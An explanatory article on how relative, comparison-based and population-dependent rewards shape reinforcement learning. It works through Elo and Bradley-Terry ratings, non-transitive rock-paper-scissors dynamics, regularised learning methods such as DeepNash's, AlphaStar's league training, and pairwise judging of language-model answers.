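# How relative and population-dependent rewards shape what trained models learn

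## What makes a reward relative

A relative reward is a training signal that scores a machine-learning model by comparing it with others. For example, a chess program might earn a point for beating a copy of itself, or a chatbot might earn a point whenever a judge, human or machine, prefers its answer to another one. An absolute reward depends only on the behaviour and the task. A script that checks whether the answer to a sum is 42 gives the same reward however many others got it right. Game-playing programs have long trained on wins and losses, and developers of large language models now use both kinds of reward, often on the same model.

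### How a reward changes behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes it as a loop. The learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment and acts. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. In most modern systems, a neural network computes those probabilities. Broadly, the adjustment makes an action more likely if more reward than usual followed it, and less likely if less did. Over many rounds, behaviour that leads to more reward becomes common and other behaviour becomes rare. The adjustment does not account for why the reward followed. In chess, the agent gets +1 for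 a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and only when the game ends, so a simple algorithm will reinforce every move of a won game, including the blunders.

A reward can be absolute or relative, depending on how the designer calculates it. Developers can often write automatic checks for mathematics problems and programming tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats training on such checks as a separate method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A correct solution earns one point throughout training, so this reward is absolute. A win against an opponent also earns one point, but that reward is relative because the same behaviour may earn nothing against a different opponent.

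The same judge can give either an absolute or a relative reward. If the judge sees only one essay and gives it seven out of ten, the reward is absolute, though noisy. If the judge is asked which of two essays is better, the reward is relative. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to write long open-ended answers, includes both kinds among its baselines. In some, a judge scores each answer alone, and in another, the reward is the share of pairwise comparisons that an answer wins.

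### Two policies and a changing pool

Suppose policy A wins 90% of its games against weak opponents and 40% against strong ones, while policy B wins 70% and 60%. If a share w of the opponent pool is weak, A's expected score is 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w), and B's is 0.7w + 0.6(1 − w).

| Pool of opponents | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% weak, 20% strong | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 50% weak, 50% strong | 0.65 | 0.65 |
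| 20% weak, 80% strong | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Policies A and B stay the same in every row, and only the pool of opponents changes. A learner that sometimes plays like A and sometimes like B will drift towards A in the first pool and towards B in the last, and the drift will reverse if the pool gets tougher halfway through training. Which policy is better therefore depends on the opponents. A designer who worried about the worst case would choose B in every row, because B never scores below 0.60 against either type of opponent while A falls to 0.40, but an average score doesn't take the worst case into account.

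This reward is population-dependent as well as relative. Against a single frozen opponent, a win is still relative, but the reward for each policy doesn't change. If the weak players were the whole pool and never learned, A would earn 0.90 and B 0.70 indefinitely.

Something similar to the example happens when people rank language models. AlpacaEval, an automatic test, scores a model by how often an AI judge prefers its answers to those of one fixed baseline model. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline and found that the order of the others depended on the choice, even though no model was retrained in between. For instance, the rankings with Llama-3-70B and with Claude-3-Opus as the baseline were inconsistent with each other.

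### The vocabulary of games

Most of the terms for describing such situations come from game theory, and rock-paper-scissors can illustrate nearly all of them. The game's payoff matrix lists what each row's strategy earns against each column's strategy.

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

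The rows and columns of a payoff matrix can represent whole trained agents instead of single moves. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019), each agent has one row and one column, and each entry records how well the row agent does against the column agent.

The game is zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses. The players' win rates add up to one instead of zero, but subtracting a half from each makes them add up to zero without changing the strategy.

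A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Against an opponent who plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, paper scores an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per round. Rock scores −0.1 and scissors −0.2, so the best response is to play paper every time.

At a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the equilibrium of a symmetric zero-sum game as a mixture that beats or ties every other agent, so it can stand in for the best player in games that have none. This is a cautious strategy, since a player who mixes evenly in rock-paper-scissors cannot lose on average but also gains nothing on average against an opponent who always plays rock.

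Exploitability measures how far a policy is from that safety: it is the amount that a best-responding opponent can gain against it beyond the value of the game, which here is zero. The player with the 50-30-20 mixture has an exploitability of 0.3, the player who always plays rock has one of 1, and the even mixer has 0. *Generative Evolutionary Meta-Solver (GEMS)* (2025) gives the formula for a mixture σ and a payoff matrix M:

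exploitability(σ) = maxᵢ (Mσ)ᵢ − σᵀMσ

The first term is the highest reward any single reply gets against the mixture. The second is the mixture's reward against itself, which is zero in any symmetric zero-sum game. With only three moves, the maximum is easy to find. In Go or StarCraft, researchers have to train an opponent to search for it, and the result is only a lower bound because another opponent might do better against the mixture.

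A game is transitive if A must beat C whenever A beats B and B beats C, as in a footrace where each runner always runs the same time. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper. Balduzzi and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which every agent has a rating f and the payoff of v against w is f(v) − f(w). In such a game, the choice of training opponent doesn't affect which policy scores highest, because changing the opponent shifts every policy's payoff by the same amount. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive part, in this stricter sense, and a cyclic part, in which an agent's wins against some opponents must balance its losses to others. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic.

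Non-stationarity means that the reward for the same behaviour changes during training. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of two learners playing rock-paper-scissors. While the first always plays rock, the second earns +1 by playing paper. Once the first has learned to play scissors, paper earns the second −1. More generally, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the rules of the game stay fixed, because the other agents update their policies. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms are proven to settle on a good policy under certain conditions, including a fixed environment. When an opponent's policy keeps changing, those guarantees no longer apply, and learning can cycle through the same policies without settling.

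### One number per player

Organisers of competitions have long wanted to turn a list of wins and losses into a single score for each competitor. The Bradley-Terry model does so by giving each competitor i a strength pᵢ greater than zero and setting

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

If one competitor has three times the strength of the other, it wins three games in four. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = e^(rᵢ), gives the form that language-model developers use:

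P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

As Lambert points out, only the difference between scores matters. Adding a hundred to every score changes no prediction, so a score from this model is meaningless by itself. In training on human preferences, the competitors are answers to the same question, and a neural network learns to score them from people's choices between pairs.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, are the same model on another scale:

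P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64, counting a draw as half a win. The conversion table in the regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives the same figure for leads of 99 to 106 points, and 0.76 for a lead of 200. After each game a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings respond. FIDE's K is 20 for most established players rated below 2400. With that K, a favourite with a 100-point lead gains about 7 points by winning and loses about 13 by losing. Beating weaker players therefore adds little to a rating, a correction that a plain win rate lacks.

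The correction works only to the extent that one number can describe a player. If the Elo formula held exactly, the higher-rated of two policies would have the better chance against every opponent, and no change in the pool could reverse their order. Policies A and B above break the formula. A's results put it about 382 points above the weak opponents and 70 below the strong ones, which implies a gap of about 452 points between weak and strong. B's results imply a gap of about 77, so no set of ratings fits both policies. Ratings can fail in this way even without a cycle in the results. Here, A beats the weak opponents and loses to the strong ones, and B beats both.

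Xu and colleagues found much the same in AI judging. On individual prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models were inconsistent in roughly 4% to 8% of cases. For example, it preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. These inconsistencies disappeared when results were averaged over all prompts and each pair of answers was shown in both orders. But the win rates still didn't match the predictions of any single set of scores, and the rankings still changed with the baseline. The absence of cycles on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that its order would stay the same with different opponents.

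### What the model competes against

A reward can be relative to four quite different things, and they differ mainly in how quickly the comparison changes and who controls it.

A live opponent learns at the same time as the learner it plays. It may be a separate learner or, in self-play, the current copy of the learner itself. Each update to either side changes how much reward the other's behaviour earns, so non-stationarity is most severe in this case. In self-play, the learner's win rate also doesn't measure its progress, because it plays an equal and scores about half at any skill level. Designers need to test it against an outside opponent, such as a fixed program or human players.

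A population of stored past opponents changes more slowly. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a general method that keeps a population of policies, trains a new one against opponents drawn from it, adds the new policy to the population, measures how all the policies do against each other, and recalculates how often to draw each opponent. A stored policy no longer learns, so the reward for beating it in a given way is fixed. The mixture of opponents still changes, as in the example of A and B, but here the designer sets it. Drawing mostly weak old versions may reinforce a different style of play from drawing mostly strong recent ones.

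A language model's answers can also compete with each other. The developer has the model write several answers to the same question, a judge compares them in pairs, and each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight answers there are 28 possible pairs, and each answer takes part in seven. Each comparison is worth exactly one point, so the average reward is always one half, however good the model becomes. An answer that beat six of its seven rivals early in training might beat only one of seven later, against better rivals, and training would then make it less likely instead of more. To reduce the number of comparisons, *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new answer with only three earlier ones: the best, the worst and the middle-ranked so far. An answer's raw win rate would then depend partly on which opponents it happened to face, so the method fits Bradley-Terry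 scores instead.

This case is easy to confuse with a common way of processing absolute rewards. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models, takes a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. How strongly training reinforces a correct answer therefore depends on the other answers. If three of eight answers pass an automatic check, those three become more likely, but if all eight pass, the rewards produce no update. The reward is still absolute, so a correct answer never ranks below an incorrect one. Under a win-rate reward, the same answer can rank first in one group and last in another.

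In the remaining case, the opponents belong to somebody else. On the public website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors see two models' answers to their question and vote for one or declare a tie, and the votes are used to calculate ratings. Most of a developer's opponents there are other companies' models, which those companies release and improve on their own schedules. The votes may influence a model directly, when a developer trains on them, or indirectly, when a developer builds several versions and keeps the one with the highest rating. Choosing a version this way uses no learning algorithm, but it also makes the behaviour that wins votes more common in what the company releases.

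### Why designers use comparisons

Some tasks allow only a relative reward. The rules of chess, for example, define a win but give no score for how well anyone played. For other tasks, the usual argument for relative rewards is convenience. People often find it easier to say which of two responses they prefer than to score either one. Two raters may also give the same answer different scores but agree on which of two answers is better. Lambert reports that training on rankings is common practice, and that developers who collect finer judgments, such as an eight-point scale from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, still reduce them to a binary choice before training.

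AI judges have similar trouble with scores. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models on open-ended tasks, such as planning a trip, which have no answer key. As the model improved, its answers became more alike and the judge's scores bunched together, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. When the judge scored the same answer repeatedly, its scores varied about as much as the scores of different answers did. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so when the spread was very small, it magnified the remaining differences, which were largely noise. Having the judge compare two answers side by side gave a steadier signal, and models trained on the resulting tournament ranks did better than those trained on scores.

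Comparisons are more reliable but provide less information. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown. If both answers contain the same false claim, choosing between them does not penalize it. A sound check of each answer would, which is a good reason to prefer an absolute reward when one is available.

The other advantage of relative rewards is that the opponents can get harder as the learner improves. Balduzzi and colleagues use the Elo formula to show why this matters. If a policy's chance of winning is p, a small gain in its rating raises that chance in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 against an equal opponent. With a lead of 800 points, the policy already wins 99% of its games and p(1 − p) is about 0.01, so the same improvement changes the reward by a twenty-fifth as much and is hard to distinguish from noise. Improvement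 is just as hard to detect against an opponent 800 points stronger, because the learner almost always loses whatever it tries. Self-play keeps the opponent's strength close to the learner's, where improvement affects the reward most, and nobody has to design a series of opponents by hand or know in advance what good play looks like.

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this advantage depends on the assumption that a version that beats its predecessor is also better than all the versions before it. This is true in transitive games, but in rock-paper-scissors a learner can beat its latest opponent at every step and return to its original move after three steps.

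## Rock-paper-scissors: why learning against a moving opponent can go in circles

Most training algorithms shift only some probability towards the moves that did well, rather than switching entirely to the best reply. With the standard update, even these gradual changes don't bring play in rock-paper-scissors to the game's equilibrium, the equal mixture of the three moves.

### One update in numbers

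The multiplicative-weights update multiplies the probability of each move by an exponential of that move's payoff and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, write it as

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) e^(η vᵢ(t)) / Σₖ xₖ(t) e^(η vₖ(t))

Here xᵢ is the probability of move i, vᵢ is its average payoff against the opponent's current policy, and η is the step size. In self-play the opponent has the same policy as the learner. Suppose the policy is rock 0.50, paper 0.25 and scissors 0.25, the payoff is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and η is 1.

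| Move | Probability | Average payoff | Probability × e^payoff | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.50 | −0.25 + 0.25 = 0 | 0.500 | 0.492 |
| Paper | 0.25 | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.321 | 0.316 |
| Scissors | 0.25 | −0.50 + 0.25 = −0.25 | 0.195 | 0.192 |

Paper gains because rock is common. As paper becomes more common, scissors starts to win more often, and then rock does. Repeating the calculation gives the following policies.

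| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.0313 |
| 1 | 0.492 | 0.316 | 0.192 | 0.0298 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.607 | 0.182 | 0.0233 |
| 8 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.709 | 0.0128 |
| 12 | 0.663 | 0.027 | 0.310 | 0.0055 |

After twelve updates, the policy has completed one cycle and again plays rock most often, but it is more lopsided than at the start. The best reply to it is paper, which the learner has almost stopped playing.

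The product in the last column shows how far play is from the equal mixture. It is highest at the equal mixture, at 1/27 or about 0.037, and zero if any move has disappeared. It falls at every update. The three payoffs always add up to zero, so the three exponentials multiply to 1, and the product changes only because rescaling divides each probability by the same total, Z. Since e^y is at least 1 + y, Z is at least 1 plus η times the policy's average payoff against itself, and that payoff is zero. So Z is at least 1, and as long as every move has some probability, it equals 1 only at the equal mixture. In the first update Z is 1.016, so the product shrinks by a factor of 1.016³.

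Smaller steps slow the spiral down. Halving η cuts the fall per update to about a quarter, but each lap then takes about twice as many updates, so the loss per lap only halves. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the update becomes the replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary biology:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (vᵢ − Σₖ xₖvₖ)

In self-play the sum on the right is zero, so the logarithm of the product changes at a rate equal to the sum of the three payoffs. That sum is also zero, so the product stays constant. Play therefore follows a closed curve forever, without moving closer to the equal mixture or further from it.

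Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a general version for two-player zero-sum games in continuous time. If some equilibrium uses every move, then from almost any starting point play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. This holds for a family of learning rules, even if the two players use different ones. If no equilibrium uses every move, the players gradually stop using the moves that appear in no equilibrium, and play can keep cycling among the rest. Self-play in such games therefore learns to drop bad moves but doesn't settle on the right proportions of the good ones.

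Computers have to learn in finite steps, so the outward spiral is the more realistic case. Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, shows that the errors from these steps accumulate however small the steps are, and push play towards the edge, where some move has almost no probability. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, found the same movement away from equilibrium with step sizes that shrink over time and with other learning rules, including gradient descent. According to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), players who learn from sampled moves also end up near the edge. Their policies can keep changing there. Cheung proves that, for small enough steps and a single equilibrium that uses every move, at least two of the probabilities repeatedly fall almost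 to zero and recover.

### The average can converge when the latest policy does not

The average of the policies is much less exploitable than any one of them. The starting policy and the next eleven have exploitabilities between 0.21 and 0.65, while their average, about (0.265, 0.331, 0.403), has an exploitability of only 0.07. This is because the excess of paper in one part of the lap largely offsets the excess of scissors in another.

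The usual explanation relies on regret, which is the average payoff the best single move would have earned over the whole run, minus the learner's own average payoff. In self-play, the learner's average payoff is zero. A fixed move's average payoff against a series of policies is the same as its payoff against their average, so the learner's regret equals the exploitability of its average policy. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in continuous time, regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/t whatever the opponent does, so the average policy approaches equilibrium while the current policy keeps cycling.

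The guarantee is weaker with finite steps. Cheung explains that the classic proof, by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, requires a step size chosen for the planned number of rounds, T. The average policy is then within about 1/√T of equilibrium. If the step size stays fixed while training continues indefinitely, the proof only guarantees an error at most proportional to the step size.

Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, separates the average from the current policy even more sharply. In every round, each player makes the best reply to the mixture of moves the opponent has played so far. Suppose both players start with rock and repeat their last move when best replies tie. They play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on. From the third run on, each run is three rounds longer than the one before but makes up a smaller share of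 all rounds played so far, so the frequencies approach one third each. The current policy is always a single move, with an exploitability of 1.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, but convergence can be very slow. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) recounts that the early upper bound on the error after t rounds was proportional to t^(−1/(m+n−2)) for a game with m and n moves. For a three-by-three game, that allows a tenfold reduction in error to take 10,000 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error falls as t^(−1/2), which would take only 100 times as many. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) reports that this rate holds for a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors, but it does not hold for all games. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound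 for Fictitious Play*, constructed a ten-by-ten game with a rate no better than t^(−1/3), and *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* proves that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero.

All these guarantees are about the average, but developers usually deploy a single checkpoint, often the last. A checkpoint taken after ten updates of the rock-paper-scissors run, for example, plays paper 5% of the time and has an exploitability of 0.64. Deploying the average is easy when a policy is just three numbers, but averaging the weights of old copies of a neural network doesn't generally average their behaviour. A developer would have to store the copies and pick one at random before each game, or train another network to imitate their combined play. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) points out that a good average describes a training run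 as a whole and is weak evidence about the policy at any particular time.

Experiments by Balduzzi and colleagues in 2019 suggest that a final checkpoint can leave out much of what training produced. They compared self-play with three methods that keep a population of agents. In one game, Colonel Blotto, two players each divide ten coins among three areas, the larger bid takes each area, and the player with more areas wins. Self-play came last when judged by its final agent, but it slightly outperformed two of the other methods when judged by all the agents it had produced along the way. In differentiable Lotto, another resource-allocation game, counting all the agents narrowed the gap, but self-play still came last.

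### What a rating leaves out

Whether self-play improves or goes in circles depends on how much of a game is cyclic. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) separates the cyclic part of a table of results from the part that ratings explain. The method first converts each win probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that an even match scores zero. Each player's rating is the average of its row, including a zero for playing itself. Subtracting the rating differences from the table leaves the cyclic part.

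Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with log-odds of 2 (an 88% chance), and A beats C with log-odds of 1 (73%). The ratings are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

| Pairing | Result | Rating difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| B against C | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| A against C | +1 | +2 | −1 |

The remainder is a game of rock-paper-scissors, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even though the original results contain no cycle and A is the best player. A table can therefore have a clear order and still be partly cyclic in this sense. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games tend to be transitive in their order of strength but not additive in the way Elo requires.

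Elo ratings cannot capture which move beats which in rock-paper-scissors. The ratings stop drifting when every player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If all pairs meet equally often, each move wins half its matches. Equal ratings predict exactly that, so all three moves get the same rating. Elo then gives paper a 50% chance against rock, although paper always wins.

The tie also depends on who is in the pool. If a second copy of scissors joins, rock wins two matches out of three and its rating goes up. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi and colleagues warn that this could mislead training methods that use Elo to decide which agents to keep. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) cites earlier work showing that the ratings may never converge if players are matched by rating.

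Strong Go programs can also beat each other in a circle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* fitted Elo ratings to eight programs, including two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a value network and the other a policy network, and a rival program, Zen. The value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three matchups, giving the policy version a 59% chance against the value version and the value version a 58% chance against Zen. Adding two more numbers to each program's rating was enough to predict all three favourites correctly.

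Those two numbers can be treated as a position on a disc. In the "disc game", an agent beats any opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and the margin grows with both agents' distance from the centre. Rock, scissors and paper, placed anticlockwise in that order at equal intervals, beat one another in the usual way. An agent at the centre ties with everyone. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show that a sum of disc games can represent essentially any symmetric zero-sum game, exactly or to any desired accuracy. In these coordinates the replicator dynamics become a set of linked oscillators, so the orbit in rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case of a much more general pattern.

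### Are cycles rarer among strong players?

If every game were as cyclic as rock-paper-scissors, self-play could not have produced strong chess and Go programs. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height stands for skill and width for the number of cycles among players of similar skill. The shape is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play very well or to lose to everybody. It is wide in the middle because there are many styles at that level, each good against some and bad against others.

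Go provably contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Players can use the early moves to signal which strategy they are following. Both then look up which of them is supposed to win, and the other player loses on purpose. The board has room for at least 1,000 bits of such signals, enough to distinguish 2^1000 strategies. Few people would play like this, and the proof doesn't show that ordinary mid-level play is cyclic or that expert play isn't.

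Czarnecki and colleagues tested this experimentally. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 players with standard search programs, varying the depth of search and the random seed, and included some that tried to lose. They found the equilibrium of the table of payoffs between these players, set aside the strategies it used as the top cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. A large cluster means many strategies are needed to cover one another's weaknesses. In the real-world games they studied, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II, the clusters were largest at middling skill, but in Blotto they kept growing as skill increased.

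They then ran a simple learning process on these tables. It started with a population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but populations above a certain size, which varied by game, nearly always reached the best strategy. No population was large enough to do this in the disc game, and a single strategy was enough in a game that followed the Elo formula exactly.

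This supports the hypothesis for the strategies in the tables, but a narrow top could also mean that the search programs found too few ways to beat strong players. Balduzzi and colleagues had warned in 2019 that an agent that looks worse overall may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet. Later work on Go challenged the spinning-top picture when researchers found weak, specialised opponents that beat superhuman programs.

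### Making the latest policy converge

A designer can change the update so that the latest policy converges, instead of averaging old policies. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) analyses an "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights, which counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before, to forecast where the opponent is heading. A more common approach in deep learning is regularisation, which in this setting penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy.

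Magnetic mirror descent, from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, uses a fixed reference ρ, known as the magnet:

πₜ₊₁ ∝ [πₜ ρ^(αη) e^(η qₜ)]^(1/(1+αη))

Here π is the policy, q holds the payoffs of the moves and α sets the strength of the pull. With α = 0, this is the multiplicative-weights update. With α = 1, η = 1 and the equal mixture as the magnet, the policy (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) becomes about (0.412, 0.330, 0.257). The product of the probabilities rises from 0.0313 to 0.0351, so play spirals inwards, towards the equal mixture.

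Sokota and colleagues prove that play converges if the step size η is at most α/L², where α is the strength of the pull and L is the largest payoff, and that the distance to the limit shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per update. Halving α also halves the largest permitted step, so training takes roughly four times as many updates.

A strong pull also has a drawback, because play converges to a quantal response equilibrium, which is generally not a Nash equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, players favour better moves but still sometimes play worse ones. The two equilibria coincide in ordinary rock-paper-scissors because the magnet is already at the Nash equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) uses a variant that doubles the payoffs whenever someone plays paper, which moves the Nash equilibrium to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). With α = 1 and an equal mixture as the magnet, play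 settles at about (0.31, 0.27, 0.43), where a best-responding opponent can gain 0.23 per round.

Regularised Nash dynamics avoids this by moving the reference. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) used it to train DeepNash, a program for Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. The method first changes the rewards. When a player chooses a move more often than the reference does, it lowers that player's reward and raises the opponent's by the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. It then runs the replicator dynamics on the changed game. A distance that would stay constant in the original game now shrinks, and play reaches a single fixed point. That point becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

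Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. The starting reference chooses heads 99.9% of the time. At the first fixed point, the players choose heads with probabilities 0.896 and 0.263. Solving the equations again from there gives about 0.47 and 0.39. Each changed game has the wrong solution, but the sequence of solutions converges to the Nash equilibrium.

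DeepNash won over 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs and 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon website, which placed it third in the all-time rankings. These results show that it plays well, but they don't measure its exploitability, because finding a best response in Stratego takes too much computation. The convergence proof covers an idealised version that has exact payoffs and runs all the way to each fixed point, whereas DeepNash used a neural network, estimated payoffs from sampled games and moved on after a set number of updates. Perolat and colleagues also had to filter out unlikely moves, because the network gave every blunder some probability.

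The guarantees for both regularised methods apply to two-player zero-sum games in which both sides learn by the same rule. Some preference-training algorithms for language models build on these dynamics. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues note that if each player adapts without knowing the other's payoffs, no learning rule can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point.

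## StarCraft II and Core War: training against a store of past opponents

A designer can also stabilize self-play by changing the opponents instead of the update rule, usually by keeping past copies of the learner among them. The best-known example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II.

### How a learner forgets

A learner that trains only against its latest opponent gets no reward for skills that this opponent doesn't test. Suppose a StarCraft player has learned to defend against an early attack, and its opponent then stops attacking early. Defences use resources, so the learner now does slightly better when it builds fewer of them, and training reinforces the change. After enough updates, it may lose to the attack it used to beat. This weakness doesn't show up in its training results, because no opponent in training attacks early any more.

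Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, measured this kind of forgetting in a chase between two simulated drones. The pursuer earned reward for keeping the evader close and in view, and the evader for staying far away or out of view. In one version of the training, each drone trained only against the other's latest policy. The researchers then tested saved pursuers against a frozen copy of the evader from 10,000 updates into the run. In two separate runs, the pursuers saved at that same point kept this evader in view 73% and 71% of the time. The final pursuers, after about 30,000 updates, did so only 54% and 43% of the time, although they kept their current opponents in view 91% and 79% of the time.

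### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's buildings. Players choose one of three races with different units, and they can see an opponent's units only when their own are close enough. Many strategies beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained a neural network to imitate human play in 971,000 recorded games. They then improved it through reinforcement learning with a relative reward: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. To keep the network using human strategies, they added smaller rewards for following build orders from human games and a penalty for straying from the imitation policy.

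In the second stage, twelve agents trained side by side for 44 days. The system periodically saved a frozen copy of an agent as a future opponent, and this collection, called the league, grew to almost 900 players. The agents belonged to three groups, each with different opponents.

Three main agents, one for each race, were meant to play against people. Each main agent played 35% of its games against the current main agents and 50% against frozen players from the whole league. The remaining 15% went to older main agents that it could no longer beat and to past exploiters that had found weaknesses in the main agents. If there were no such opponents, it used these games for more self-play. The system saved a copy of each main agent every two billion steps and never restarted the agents themselves.

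Three main exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the three current main agents. An exploiter that beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games left a frozen copy in the league and restarted from the imitation policy, which encouraged it to find a different weakness. It did the same after four billion steps even if it had not reached that win rate. If its chance of winning was below 20%, it played half of its games against older versions of the main agents.

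Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. Each trained against frozen players of every type and added a frozen copy of itself to the league after beating each of them in more than 70% of games, or after two billion steps. It then had a one-in-four chance of restarting from the imitation policy. No other agents trained specifically to beat the league exploiters, so the exploiters' strategies could be fragile.

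Every agent got the same reward for a win, but the agents faced different opponents, so different behaviour earned that reward. A main exploiter could earn the full reward with a trick that beat the three main agents, even if it would have failed against any other opponent. The same trick would have earned a main agent much less, because a main agent faced many kinds of opponent. Once a copy of the exploiter had joined the league, however, the main agents could win more by learning to defend against the trick.

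### How often to play each opponent

Choosing uniformly from hundreds of frozen players would waste many games on opponents that the learner almost always beats. AlphaStar therefore used prioritised fictitious self-play. If x is the learner's chance of beating opponent B, the probability of choosing B is

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C)

where the sum covers all the candidates. The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, a power of the learner's loss rate. A larger p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents, and p = 2 squares the loss rate. The other weighting, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. AlphaStar used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling.

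Suppose the pool contains three opponents, which the learner beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The learner's squared loss rates against them are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, which add up to 1.07. Dividing each by the total gives the second row of the table.

| Weighting | Share of games: opponent beaten 90% of the time | Beaten 50% | Beaten 10% | Learner's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
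| Squared loss rate | 1% | 23% | 76% | 20% |
| x(1 − x) | 21% | 58% | 21% | 50% |

Suppose a change in the learner's play would raise its win rate against the hardest opponent by 10 percentage points and lower it against the easiest by 20. Its average result would fall by 3.3 points with equal shares and by 2.1 points with shares based on x(1 − x). With shares based on squared loss rates, it would rise by 7.4 points, so training would reinforce the change.

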